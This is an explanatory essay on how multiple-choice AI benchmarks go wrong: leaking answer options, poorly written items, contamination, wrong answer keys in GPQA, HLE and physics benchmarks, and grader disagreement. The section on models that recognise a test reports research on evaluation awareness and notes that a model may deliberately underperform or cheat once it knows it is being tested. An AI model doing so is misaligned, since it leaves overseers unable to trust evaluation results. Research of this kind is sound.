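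*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct 42% of the time in the biology part. Options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B" are also usually correct. The researchers tested a small model on each question with the options in all 24 possible orders, and it answered 172 questions correctly in every order. Given only the options, without the question, it still answered 39 of those 172 correctly in every order.

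Sometimes the question itself contains the answer. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the example of a cybersecurity question that asks for the purpose of a software setting named "max_len". The correct answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) studied whether filtering a model's training data can keep it from learning dangerous biology. Following *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), it also tested whether models could answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone, using all 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. Three models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. The highest scorer, Llama 3.3, probably had not memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ended before WMDP's release.

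All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly without seeing the question text. The researchers removed these and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset. A model they trained without filtering scored 53% on the full set, 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the rest. Clues, or questions that were easy for other reasons, had therefore added about ten points to its score.

The robust subset probably still contains clues. The published percentages imply that Llama 3.3 answered about 291 of the 868 remaining questions (34%) correctly from the options alone, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The filter removed only the questions that all three models got right, so a question could remain if one model missed its clue.

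The most common clue is a correct answer that is longer than the wrong ones. It arises when a careful specialist qualifies the right answer until it is beyond dispute, then writes three short wrong ones. A single domain expert wrote and validated the questions in *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on the physics and operation of MRI scanners. A later audit found that in 84.9% of them, the correct option was more than 1.3 times as long as the average wrong one. Five models all scored 8 to 20 points higher on those questions. Those questions may also be easier for other reasons, so the length clue may not explain the whole gap.

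Clues in the answer options may matter more with newer models. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with the options either visible or hidden while the model reasoned. Models that reason before answering were especially good at using the options.

### BenchMarker's audit of twelve benchmarks

Schools and universities have dealt with these faults for decades, and *BenchMarker* applies their rules to AI benchmarks. It uses LLM judges to look for three kinds of flaw. Its developers checked the judges against labels from computer-science researchers. The last column of the table gives the share of items on which the judge and the human agreed, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect.

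| Flaw | How BenchMarker looks for it | Best agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | It searches Google for the question and answer, and an LLM checks whether a result contains the item almost word for word | 71%, kappa 0.44 |
| Shortcuts | Three LLMs answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. The item is flawed if they choose correctly but guess a different question | 82%, kappa 0.61 |
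| Writing errors | LLMs check the item against 19 rules from a rubric for nursing exams | 82%, kappa 0.53 |

The 82% agreement with humans on writing errors is not much higher than the 74% a judge would reach by never reporting an error. On questions from university courses, the best LLM judge reached a kappa of only 0.33, while an older tool tuned on those questions reached 0.48. A specialist's questions may well resemble course exams more than AI benchmarks, so BenchMarker's flags are best used to choose which questions a person should reread. The contamination check is usually right when it flags a question, but it misses many contaminated ones, so it probably undercounts them.

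The 19 rules would be familiar to any experienced examiner. For example, a question should pose one clear problem and have one best answer. Wrong options should be plausible and about as long as the right one, and "all of the above" should not appear. Educators consider a question unacceptable if it breaks two or more rules. BenchMarker's audit sampled up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks, and in seven of them more than 90% of the sampled questions broke at least two rules.

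Benchmarks that reuse student exam questions had far fewer writing errors than those written by crowdworkers or generated automatically. Questions in MMLU, which draws on exams in many subjects, broke 12% of the writing rules on average, compared with more than 40% for HellaSwag, whose wrong options came from a model. But exam questions were more often online, many of them as study aids such as flashcards and pages on tutoring sites. BenchMarker found 45% of the sampled MMLU questions on web pages and none of the HellaSwag ones. Borrowing questions from a licensing exam therefore improves the wording but raises the risk that the model has already seen them.

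The flaws affect scores in different directions. Averaged across benchmarks, ten models scored 75% on items with two or more writing errors and 84% on the others, presumably because some confusing questions led to wrong answers. Models scored slightly higher on contaminated items on average, 78% against 76%, but the effect varied by benchmark. Scores on contaminated items were ten points higher in MMLU but lower in eight of the 12 benchmarks. Removing items with writing errors moved some models up or down the ranking by as many as two places, while removing contaminated items or items with shortcuts left the ranking unchanged.

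BenchMarker also shows why a model that answers correctly without seeing the question has not always exploited a fault in the item. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the items from the options alone. But in most cases they had also inferred the question, and only 6% of the items counted as shortcuts. A pharmacist might likewise use real knowledge to infer a question from four options about drug combinations.

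Repairing questions can introduce new flaws. MMLU-Pro used LLMs to write extra wrong options to make MMLU harder. According to BenchMarker, the share of items with an implausible wrong option rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. For one question whose answer was "zero", an LLM added "does not change" as a wrong option, although it meant the same thing. BenchMarker also tested whether three LLMs could correct the writing errors in TruthfulQA. They left at least two errors in about two-thirds of the questions and added new errors to more than half.

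### Test-writing skill or ML knowledge

Most of these faults come from a lack of test-writing skill. The rules against long correct answers and "all of the above" are older than LLMs, and many teachers know them, but ML training doesn't teach them. AI researchers wrote TruthfulQA, and 97% of the items in BenchMarker's rewriting experiment broke two or more rules before rewriting.

The advantage of exam questions may come from review as much as from the writers' skill, because exam boards often review questions and try them out on students. Subject matter may also play a part. Exam-based benchmarks test school and university subjects, while many of the others test common sense, where it is harder to write a question with only one good answer. SuperGPQA, which experts wrote with help from LLMs, had the fewest writing errors of the benchmarks that did not come from exams, which is encouraging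 for specialists but is evidence from only one benchmark.

ML knowledge also helps a question writer recognise that an online flashcard may be in a model's training data. Someone with ML experience is more likely to think of giving a model the answer options without the question, a check that makes little sense for a student, but anyone can learn to do this in a few minutes. It is harder to tell whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, and an examiner's training offers little help because students always know they are sitting an exam.

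### Models that recognise a test

By 2025, researchers had good evidence that LLMs could often distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 identified tests of its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended) as tests, and often identified their exact purpose.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested whether 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked each model which was which, using several wordings of the question. Their measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more evaluation-like than a random real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from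 each of the three large American developers did better than its predecessors. Current models are newer than those tested and can probably do at least as well.

Three of the strongest models gave a group of well-known benchmarks an average score above 0.83, where 1 means the model classified the transcript as a test in answer to every question. But models also classified some real conversations as tests, with an average score of about 0.5 in a side experiment on real coding sessions. A model that classifies the pharmacist's item as a test may therefore classify a real patient's message the same way.

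Li and colleagues asked the models directly, which probably shows the most they can recognise rather than what they notice unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models, and it could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7. This result needs some caution, because Epifantsev and colleagues cite a study in which such classifiers mostly picked up the usual format of benchmark questions. The advice for an author is much the same either way, which is to avoid lettered lists of options and tidy case summaries, since both are easy to change.

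Recognising a test can raise or lower a model's score. The model may behave better because it is being observed, or worse because it infers that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It may also underperform on purpose, or use the knowledge that it is in a test to cheat. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which changing the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed models' safety-related behaviour. There is no general correction for these effects that a hospital could apply to its score.

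### Checks an author can run

The easiest checks to run don't need a model. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) applies fixed rules to each question, such as always choosing the longest option, the shortest, the odd one out, or the one that shares the most words with the question. With four options, each rule should be right about a quarter of the time, or on about 50 of the pharmacist's 200 questions. Chance alone would seldom produce more than 62 correct answers. If the longest option were correct as often as it is in WMDP's biology questions, always choosing it would get 84 right.

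**Options only.** The author deletes the questions, gives a capable model the four options and asks it to choose. Suppose it gets 45% right. Let *s* be the share of items whose options give the answer away. The model gets all of those right and, on the simplest assumption, makes a pure guess on every other item:

s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.45

0.75s = 0.20, so s ≈ 0.27

Of the 200 items, 53 (about 27%) leak their answers. If the chatbot scored 80% on the full test and got all 53 of those right, it scored only about 73% on the rest.

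The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about guessing. If the model could rule out one wrong option on every item that doesn't leak, it would guess those correctly a third of the time, and the leaking share would fall to about 18%. Even under the original assumption, a 200-item test has enough sampling error that *s* could be anywhere from about 17% to 36%. For the three models in the *Deep Ignorance* study, the same formula gives a leaking share of 33% to 40% for WMDP's biology questions, close to the 32% of questions that all three answered correctly.

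The author should then ask the model to guess each missing question, as BenchMarker does. If the guess is close, the model may have used real knowledge, and the item can stay. If the guess is far off, the options need rewriting. A pharmacist should check every new wrong option, since it may be correct. The author should use a service that does not retain its users' input, to keep the items out of future training data.

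Removing the options avoids this kind of leak, but some questions make no sense without them. *Deep Ignorance* excluded 197 of the 1,273 biology questions from a version without visible options for this reason. Free-text answers also need a grader.

The author runs the test a second time with the options in reverse order. A model that knows the answer should choose the same text both times. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) found that models often choose an option by its position when they are unsure of its content. A large drop in the score may also mean that the author had put most of the correct answers in the same position. Options such as "Both A and B" need rewriting first, because reversing the order changes their meaning.

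For each item that presses for a particular reply, the author also writes a neutral version. "Just tell me in one line that I can take both" becomes "Can I take both?" Suppose the chatbot gives unsafe reassurance in 30% of replies to the first version and 4% to the second. The hospital should report both figures, because the first applies to patients who push for a yes and the second to those who simply ask. Each version needs several runs.

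For each item, the author writes a paired control, a second version in which one changed fact changes the correct answer. In the pharmacist's item, the control could replace clarithromycin with amoxicillin, an antibiotic that has no important interaction with simvastatin. A chatbot that warns against both combinations has not shown that it can recognise an interaction. It may warn about everything, or it may be responding to wording in both messages that suggests something is wrong. The pair should count as correct only if the chatbot answers both versions correctly.

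A similar comparison can reveal test cues. The pharmacist mixes her test items with real patient messages, used with permission and with names removed, and asks several models which ones come from a test. She needs the real messages as a baseline because models can flag those as tests too. If the models rate her items as much more test-like, she can look for the reason using the questions that Li and colleagues put to their models. These include whether the person making the request already seems to know what a good answer would look like, and whether the conversation has spontaneous phrasing, an informal tone and follow-up questions that react to the previous reply.

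## Checking the answer keys

An item that doesn't give away its answer can still mislead if its answer key is wrong. The key error rate is the share of items whose key is wrong or whose question has no single defensible answer. If 10 of the pharmacist's 200 items have wrong keys, a chatbot that gives perfect advice will score 95%, and the hospital may look for a weakness that isn't there. A chatbot that repeats the pharmacist's mistake will be marked correct.

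Specialists make mistakes in answer keys even in their own fields. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of very hard academic problems, asked how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine stays usable after opening in a sterile environment. The key said one hour. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, checked the pharmacy standard that the question's author had relied on. Its reviewers and an independent expert concluded that the one-hour limit applies to vials, and that staff should use an opened ampoule immediately. A chatbot that gave that answer would have been marked wrong.

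### How GPQA and HLE collected their questions

GPQA, released in 2023, contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its developers, who were ML researchers, hired people who had or were pursuing a PhD to write the questions. A second specialist in the same field answered each question and commented on it. The writer then revised it, and a third specialist answered the new version. Three skilled people from other fields then tried it with free use of the web, spending more than half an hour on average. Writers earned bonuses when the specialists agreed with their key and when the people from other fields got the question wrong.

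The specialists chose the keyed answer 65% of the time, so up to 35% of GPQA's questions could have been faulty. The true figure is probably lower, because the questions were hard and specialists may not know neighbouring areas of their own field. Their accuracy also rose to 74% when GPQA's developers discounted clear mistakes that the specialists recognised afterwards. The outsiders chose the keyed answer 34% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Having both groups' answers to every question also allowed the developers to select 198 questions on which the specialists agreed with the key and most outsiders failed.

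*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organised the HLE benchmark. Academics from around the world submitted questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. The organisers first tested each question on several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice items. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review. Reviewers rated these in two rounds, but did not have to verify the full explanation behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. After release, the organisers also invited the public to report errors.

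| | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|
| First hurdle | A specialist answers the question and suggests changes | Leading models fail the question |
| Check on the key | Specialists answer before they see it | Reviewers read it, with no duty to spend more than five minutes on the explanation |
| Check on difficulty | Skilled outsiders try with web access | The same model failures |
| What earns the writer money | Agreement among specialists, failure among outsiders | A high rating among the questions that models failed |
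| Effect of a wrong key | The writer probably loses a bonus | The question gets past the models more easily |

HLE's organisers had a harder job because they wanted thousands of questions from many disciplines, some so narrow that finding two independent specialists for each question would have been slow and expensive. But a statistical side effect of their procedure would have produced many wrong keys even if every contributor had been careful.

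### Why questions that models fail have more wrong keys

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong. Keeping only the questions that the model fails therefore removes many with correct keys and almost none with wrong ones.

Keeping only the items that a model fails can raise the share of wrong answer keys in a test. Suppose specialists write 1,000 items and give 50 of them (5%) wrong keys. If the model solves 70% of the 950 sound items, the other 285 stay in the test. If it gives the same wrong answer as the key on 5% of the bad items, it is marked wrong on the other 47 or 48, and those stay too. About 14% of the roughly 332 remaining items then have wrong keys.

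| Share of sound items the model solves | Sound items kept | Bad items kept | Wrong keys in the finished test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 760 | 47.5 | 6% |
| 70% | 285 | 47.5 | 14% |
| 90% | 95 | 47.5 | 33% |
| 98% | 19 | 47.5 | 71% |

In general, if *e* is the authors' error rate, *m* the chance that the model matches a wrong key, and *s* the share of sound items it solves:

wrong share = e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − s)]

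The authors are equally careful in every row of the table. The error rate of the finished test rises only because the model improves, so organisers who use the same filter with each new generation of models will get a test with a higher error rate each time.

The same calculation gives a rough idea of what HLE's reviewers faced. About 19% of attempts passed the model screening. If 5% of all attempts had wrong keys, and the models gave the same wrong answer as the key in one in twenty of those, about a quarter of the surviving questions would have had wrong keys before human review. This is only an illustration, because contributors could submit several versions of one question and nobody knows how often they were wrong. But it shows that HLE could have a high error rate even if its specialists were careful.

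A specialist who answers each surviving item without seeing the key can catch most of the wrong keys. Suppose this person solves 80% of the sound items and matches a wrong key 10% of the time, and the organisers drop every item on which the specialist and the key differ. In the 70% row, 228 sound items and about five bad ones remain, so the error rate falls from 14% to 2%. In the 90% row it falls from 33% to 6%. The check also removes a fifth of the sound items, including some of the hardest, and it misses errors that the item's writer and the specialist both learned from the same textbook.

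Organisers who knew ML well built HLE's model filter. A chemist who contributed one question could not have seen the filter's effect, even with more ML training. The pharmacist can create the same problem on a small scale by trying draft questions on a chatbot and discarding as too easy any it answers "correctly".

### What auditors found in HLE

FutureHouse reported in July 2025 that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Researchers have made only about five atoms of it, theory predicts it would be a solid, and some chemists doubt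 that it behaves like a noble gas. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions models would fail, which encouraged trick questions that confused the writers themselves.

A conflict with published research is good evidence against a key, but papers can be wrong too, and specialists can interpret the same paper differently. The margin of ±3.7 points presumably covers chance variation but not the auditors' mistakes.

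HLE's organisers then ran their own review. In a revised version of their paper, Phan and colleagues put disagreement among experts at 15.4% overall and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how objections are counted.

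The number of reviewers who must object before an item is flagged can greatly change the apparent error rate. In a hypothetical review, three pharmacists check the 200 items about medicines, of which 10 (5%) have wrong keys. Each reviewer notices a wrong key 60% of the time and mistakenly objects to 5% of the sound items. If one objection is enough, they flag about nine of the 10 bad items but also 27 sound ones, for an apparent error rate of 18%. If two of the three must object, they flag only one sound item but miss three or four bad ones, and the apparent rate is 4%. The first rule is better for choosing which items to recheck, and the second for choosing which to delete without rechecking.

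The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. It used experts from two outside teams, most of whom had master's degrees or doctorates, and internal reviewers at the Chinese company Alibaba. They judged each item's question, answer and explanation separately. They accepted 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

Only 27% of the items passed unchanged, but the audit does not show that the other 73% had wrong keys. Reviewers accepted an item only if they had positive evidence that both the question and the answer were right. They also revised items whose only defect was in the explanation, which graders of HLE never use. Other revisions repaired notation or formatting. Reviewers often marked items "uncertain" because they lacked the expertise to decide. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine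 and computer science, and sent doubtful items in subjects such as the humanities to the uncertain group.

The scores that Zhai and colleagues report allow a better estimate. They tested models on the text-only items before and after revision, and gave separate results for the items whose question or answer they had changed. An item that stays the same should not affect the score, so the overall gain should equal the share of changed items multiplied by the gain on those items. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 percentage points overall and 38.04 on the changed items:

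9.95 / 38.04 ≈ 0.26

The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two, so reviewers seem to have changed the question or answer of about a quarter of the text-only items. The key error rate could be lower than 26%, because some of those changes affected only the wording, or higher, because some of the uncertain items may have key errors that nobody has confirmed.

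The higher scores are weaker evidence that the new keys are right. Models' scores on the changed items rose from between 8% and 20% to between 43% and 52%, but Zhai and colleagues had used models to help identify suspicious items and suggest some of the repairs. Experts made the final decisions. If they leaned towards the models' answers when unsure, scores would have risen whether or not the keys had improved.

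Some of the corrections are hard to dispute. One medical item described a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and the key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus. Another item concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts words and a second accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the second model would accept a draft if both models were the same. The correct answer is 100% of the time, but the key gave a slightly lower rate to account for small rounding differences between hardware operations. Whoever wrote that item clearly knew some ML but needed a second person to check the reasoning.

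In a smaller check of physics questions, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 text-only HLE questions that required several steps of reasoning. They report in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* that 16 had wrong or physically impossible answers. The questions were not chosen based on whether current models failed them.

### The physics audit of September 2026

Physicists had begun to notice that models seemed to do much better in the physicists' own work than on physics benchmarks. To find out why, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers, mostly at Yale, review six benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* Three consist of original questions by specialists: the physics part of HLE; CMT-Benchmark, on the theory of condensed matter such as solids; and CritPt, on problems from current research. The other three mostly draw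 on existing exercises and exams.

For four of the benchmarks, the reviewers checked only items that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The model had up to five attempts at each item in HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one in PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. The reviewers attributed each failure to the benchmark if the question or answer key was defective, to the grader if it had marked a correct answer wrong, or to the model if its answer was wrong. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they reviewed items whether or not the model had failed them.

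| Benchmark | Items reviewed | Defective question or key | Grader's mistake | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 failures out of 202 items | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 failures out of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 failures out of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 failures out of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | Unknown | 5 |

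Some of the wrong keys were slips that a second reader could have caught quickly. One HLE item described four stars seen by two observers and asked for the ratio of two quantities, each equal to 1 minus the cosine of an angle. The key was −√2, but the correct answer is 2 − √2. The ratio can't be negative, because a cosine is never greater than 1. The author had derived the right formula and then made an arithmetic error.

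Other authors left out information that seemed too obvious to mention. A CritPt item asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two common conventions for describing spin to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. A specialist who always uses one convention may not notice that there is a choice. This is a gap in test-writing skill, like the pharmacist's failure to ask for the harm that her key required. Reviewers found defects in 60% of the items in CMT-Benchmark, whose authors were researchers in exactly this field.

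In PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the grader caused most of the apparent failures. Both use software that compares the form of two answers by fixed rules. One PHYBench item describes three identical balls on a smooth surface, tied together by a rope, with a fourth ball on top, and asks for the tension in the rope if each ball has weight *P*. The model answered P/(3√6) and the key was √6P/18. The software gave the model zero, although multiplying the top and bottom of its answer by √6 gives the key.

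A strict grader can also rank models in the wrong order. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 26.5% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%. After Ansari and colleagues replaced the grader with an LLM and removed defective items, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 90.2% and Gemini 89.9%. The original 20-point gap was mostly due to differences in how the models wrote their formulas. PHYBench's questions came from physics students, but the main problem was the grading, not the students' physics. Someone needed to read a sample of the rejected answers to catch it, and better-written questions would not have helped.

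### How much of the improvement is arithmetic

On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. Deleting items that a model has failed will raise its score whether or not the items were bad, so the rise is not further evidence that the benchmark was faulty.

The original score is equivalent to about 95.5 right answers out of 202. The reviewers deleted 86 items, all chosen from the model's failures, and left 116. If the deleted items had contributed nothing to the original score, the same 95.5 right answers would now give:

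47.3% × 202 / 116 ≈ 82%

The measured score is slightly lower. Ansari and colleagues had identified the failures in separate runs, so the model may have passed a few of the deleted items in the runs that produced the original score. Deleting items could explain the whole rise on HLE-Physics, so the rise doesn't provide further evidence for the reviewers' judgement that the 86 items were defective.

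The same calculation gives a very different result for most of the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original score | Highest score from deletion alone | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 82.3% | 78.7% |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 100% | 92.1% |
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 30.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 17.6% | 94.6% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 62.2% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 41.9% | 87.5% |

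In PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, deleting items explains only about four or five points of the score increase, and better grading explains most of the rest. CMT-Benchmark gives the clearest evidence that faulty questions and keys lowered scores. Reviewers examined every item, repaired 29 and deleted one, and the score rose by 26 points with the same grader used before and after. However, the benchmark is small, and only one reviewer checked each item. Reviewers could use AI tools, but they were instructed to outline their own approach before reading the key and to verify the result themselves.

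Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the original and corrected scores on HLE-Physics come from different sets of items, but reply that the model often answered a deleted item correctly and lost the mark because the key was wrong. That may well be true, but they did not repair and rescore those items. The model's score on the full set would be about 45% if it failed all 86 deleted items after repair, and 88% if it solved them all. The results from CMT-Benchmark make the upper part of that range more likely.

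Choosing which items to review based on one model's failures also distorts comparisons with other models. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Gemini on HLE-Physics grew from 6 points to 14 after the audit. The reviewers had deleted only items that GPT-5.6-Sol failed, which favours GPT-5.6-Sol, though the bad items may also have hidden a real difference, since no model can do well on them. On CMT-Benchmark, where they reviewed every item, its lead over Gemini shrank slightly, from 10.5 points to 9. A hospital choosing between two chatbots should therefore not select items to recheck based on only one chatbot's failures.

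The count of 86 defective items in HLE-Physics is also less certain than it appears. Two people independently reviewed 84 of the 98 items and gave the same verdict on 60. In 13 of the 24 disagreements, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model, and a third person decided. Even if the model was at fault in all 13, at least 73 items would still be defective. Every reviewer also saw the model's answer and a preliminary review written by AI, both of which could have led two reviewers to the same mistaken verdict. This problem is harder to rule out because comparing their verdicts would not reveal it.

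### CritPt and the missing solutions

The CritPt result is the most dramatic of the six and the hardest to interpret. CritPt's official solutions are not public. People who test a model submit its answers and are told only the total score, not which answers were right. The original 32.3% comes from the company Artificial Analysis, which averaged five attempts at each of the 70 problems.

Ansari and colleagues had specialists for only 56 of the problems. The specialists solved the problems themselves and graded the model's answers against their own solutions. They found 21 problems defective, repaired 19 and excluded two. The model scored 87.5% on the remaining 54.

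The repairs explain very little of this gap. On the 56 problems in their original wording, the model already scored 82.6% against the reviewers' solutions. The 14 missing problems cannot explain it either, because even if the model had failed all of them in the original test, it would have scored only about 40% on the other 56.

The two sets of markings of the same 56 problems therefore differ by about 42 points. Ansari and colleagues suspect that the original grader rejected correct answers, as happened in PHYBench. The official solutions could also be wrong, or the reviewers' own solutions could contain the same errors as the model's, since the reviewers were allowed to use AI tools. Differences between the two sets of runs may also explain a little of the gap. Nobody can separate these explanations without the official solutions and the individual marks.

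The higher figure has some independent support. Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and that its model Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%. Anthropic sells the model it was testing. It also used a different grader and a different set of corrections, so the two scores may be close partly by luck. Still, two groups of experts found that many of the problems needed repair.

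Keeping solutions private protects a test from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from finding wrong keys. To address both problems, a commissioner can give the keys to a few independent specialists under a confidentiality agreement and publish how many errors they find.

Models still make mistakes on sound questions. One HLE problem asked for the sum of three numbers. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol worked out the numbers correctly but reported the sum of their reciprocals. Ansari and colleagues also tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, without fully solving any. High corrected scores on questions with definite answers are not evidence that a model can do research.

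### Auditing right answers too

Checking the items that models fail is an easy way to find wrong keys in ordinary exams as well as research problems. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams. They reread every question that at most one model answered correctly and found two wrong keys. Both were in a 2011 high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions, so at least 8% of that exam's multiple-choice keys were wrong.

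This kind of check cannot find a wrong key when several models give the same wrong answer. Ansari and colleagues could also miss wrong keys in the four benchmarks where they reviewed only failures. In HLE-Physics, they did not examine the 104 items that GPT-5.6-Sol had passed, and on some of these the model may have repeated the question author's mistake.

For a hospital, the most dangerous items in the test are those where the answer key and the chatbot make the same mistake. If the pharmacist who wrote the key wrongly believes that two drugs are safe together and the chatbot agrees, the item counts as a success, and the chatbot may give the same advice to patients. An audit of failures will miss this item because it checks only answers marked wrong. Its corrections can therefore only raise the score or leave it unchanged.

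Suppose the chatbot passes 170 of the pharmacist's 200 items, for a score of 85%. A second pharmacist reviews the 30 failures and finds 12 in which the chatbot was right and the key was wrong. Correcting these raises the score to 182 out of 200, or 91%. She then reviews a random 50 of the 170 passes and finds two in which the chatbot matched a wrong key. At that rate, about seven of the 170 passes would be errors, which would lower the corrected score to 175 out of 200, or 87.5%.

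With two errors in a sample of 50, the number of false passes among all 170 could be anywhere from two to about 23, which would put the corrected score between roughly 80% and 90%. If the claim is that the chatbot gives safe advice, it is worth paying the second pharmacist to review the other 120 passes, writing down her own answer to each before she looks at the key.

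## Grading responses when the graders disagree

Graders with a correct answer key can still disagree about whether a response satisfies it. Suppose the chatbot tells the patient on simvastatin, "Many people take both without trouble, but check with your pharmacist first." One pharmacist passes this reply because it sends the patient to someone who will stop the combination. Her colleague fails it because a patient in a hurry will read the first half and take the tablets. Although they agree on the pharmacology, the chatbot's score depends partly on which of them grades it.

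### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two graders read the same 100 transcripts and label each one harmful or safe.

| | Second grader: harmful | Second grader: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: harmful | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| First grader: safe | 7 | 75 | 82 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The graders gave the same label to 85% of the transcripts, which is their raw agreement. But most of the labels are "safe", so the graders would often agree by chance. Someone who labelled all 100 transcripts "safe" without reading them would agree with the first grader on 82 of them.

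Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is what the graders would reach if each kept their own share of "harmful" labels but assigned them at random:

expected = 0.18 × 0.17 + 0.82 × 0.83 ≈ 0.71

kappa = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

The person who labels everything safe gets a kappa of 0. Because the estimate of 0.48 comes from only 100 transcripts, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.72.

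The two graders disagree most about the most important transcripts, the possibly harmful ones. At least one grader called 25 transcripts harmful, but both did so for only 10. The hospital could report a harm rate of 10% if it requires both votes, 17% or 18% if it uses only one grader, and 25% if either vote is enough.

Kappa depends on how common harmful responses are, as well as on how often the graders agree. If each grader had called half the transcripts harmful and they had still agreed on 85%, kappa would have been 0.70. Comparing kappas from two tests is therefore risky unless harmful responses are about equally common in both.

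Medical benchmarks often report macro-F1 instead. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, explains that it gives the rare label as much weight as the common one. For each label, F1 is twice the number of transcripts that both graders gave that label, divided by the total number of times they used it. In the example, that is 20/35 = 0.57 for "harmful" and 150/165 = 0.91 for "safe". Macro-F1 is the average, 0.74. The person who labels everything safe would score 0.45 against the first grader, so a macro-F1 of 0.7 is less impressive than it may look.

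### The limit on correlations with real outcomes

The hospital may want to know whether its grades predict anything, such as whether patients who received "harmful" replies were more likely to need treatment afterwards. Random grading errors weaken any such correlation. The standard formula from psychological testing is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the grades × reliability of the outcome measure)

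When two graders use "harmful" about equally often, kappa reasonably estimates the reliability of one grader's verdicts. If that reliability is 0.48 and the outcome is recorded perfectly, the observed correlation is not expected to exceed √0.48, or about 0.69. If the outcome records have a reliability of 0.7, the limit falls to 0.58. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as about 0.35, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that the test has little to do with patient safety.

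Averaging scores from several independent graders raises the highest expected correlation. For *k* graders who each have reliability *r*, the reliability of the average is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Three graders at 0.48 would reach 0.73, and the highest expected correlation would rise from 0.69 to 0.86. But averaging reduces only errors that differ between graders. If all three pharmacists overlook the same interaction, averaging their scores makes the result more consistent but doesn't correct the error.

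### How often professionals agree

The developers of HealthBench, the medical benchmark, also had physicians apply some of its marking criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgements, each a decision by one of 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's reply met a criterion. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, nearly all with two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two graders would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.36.

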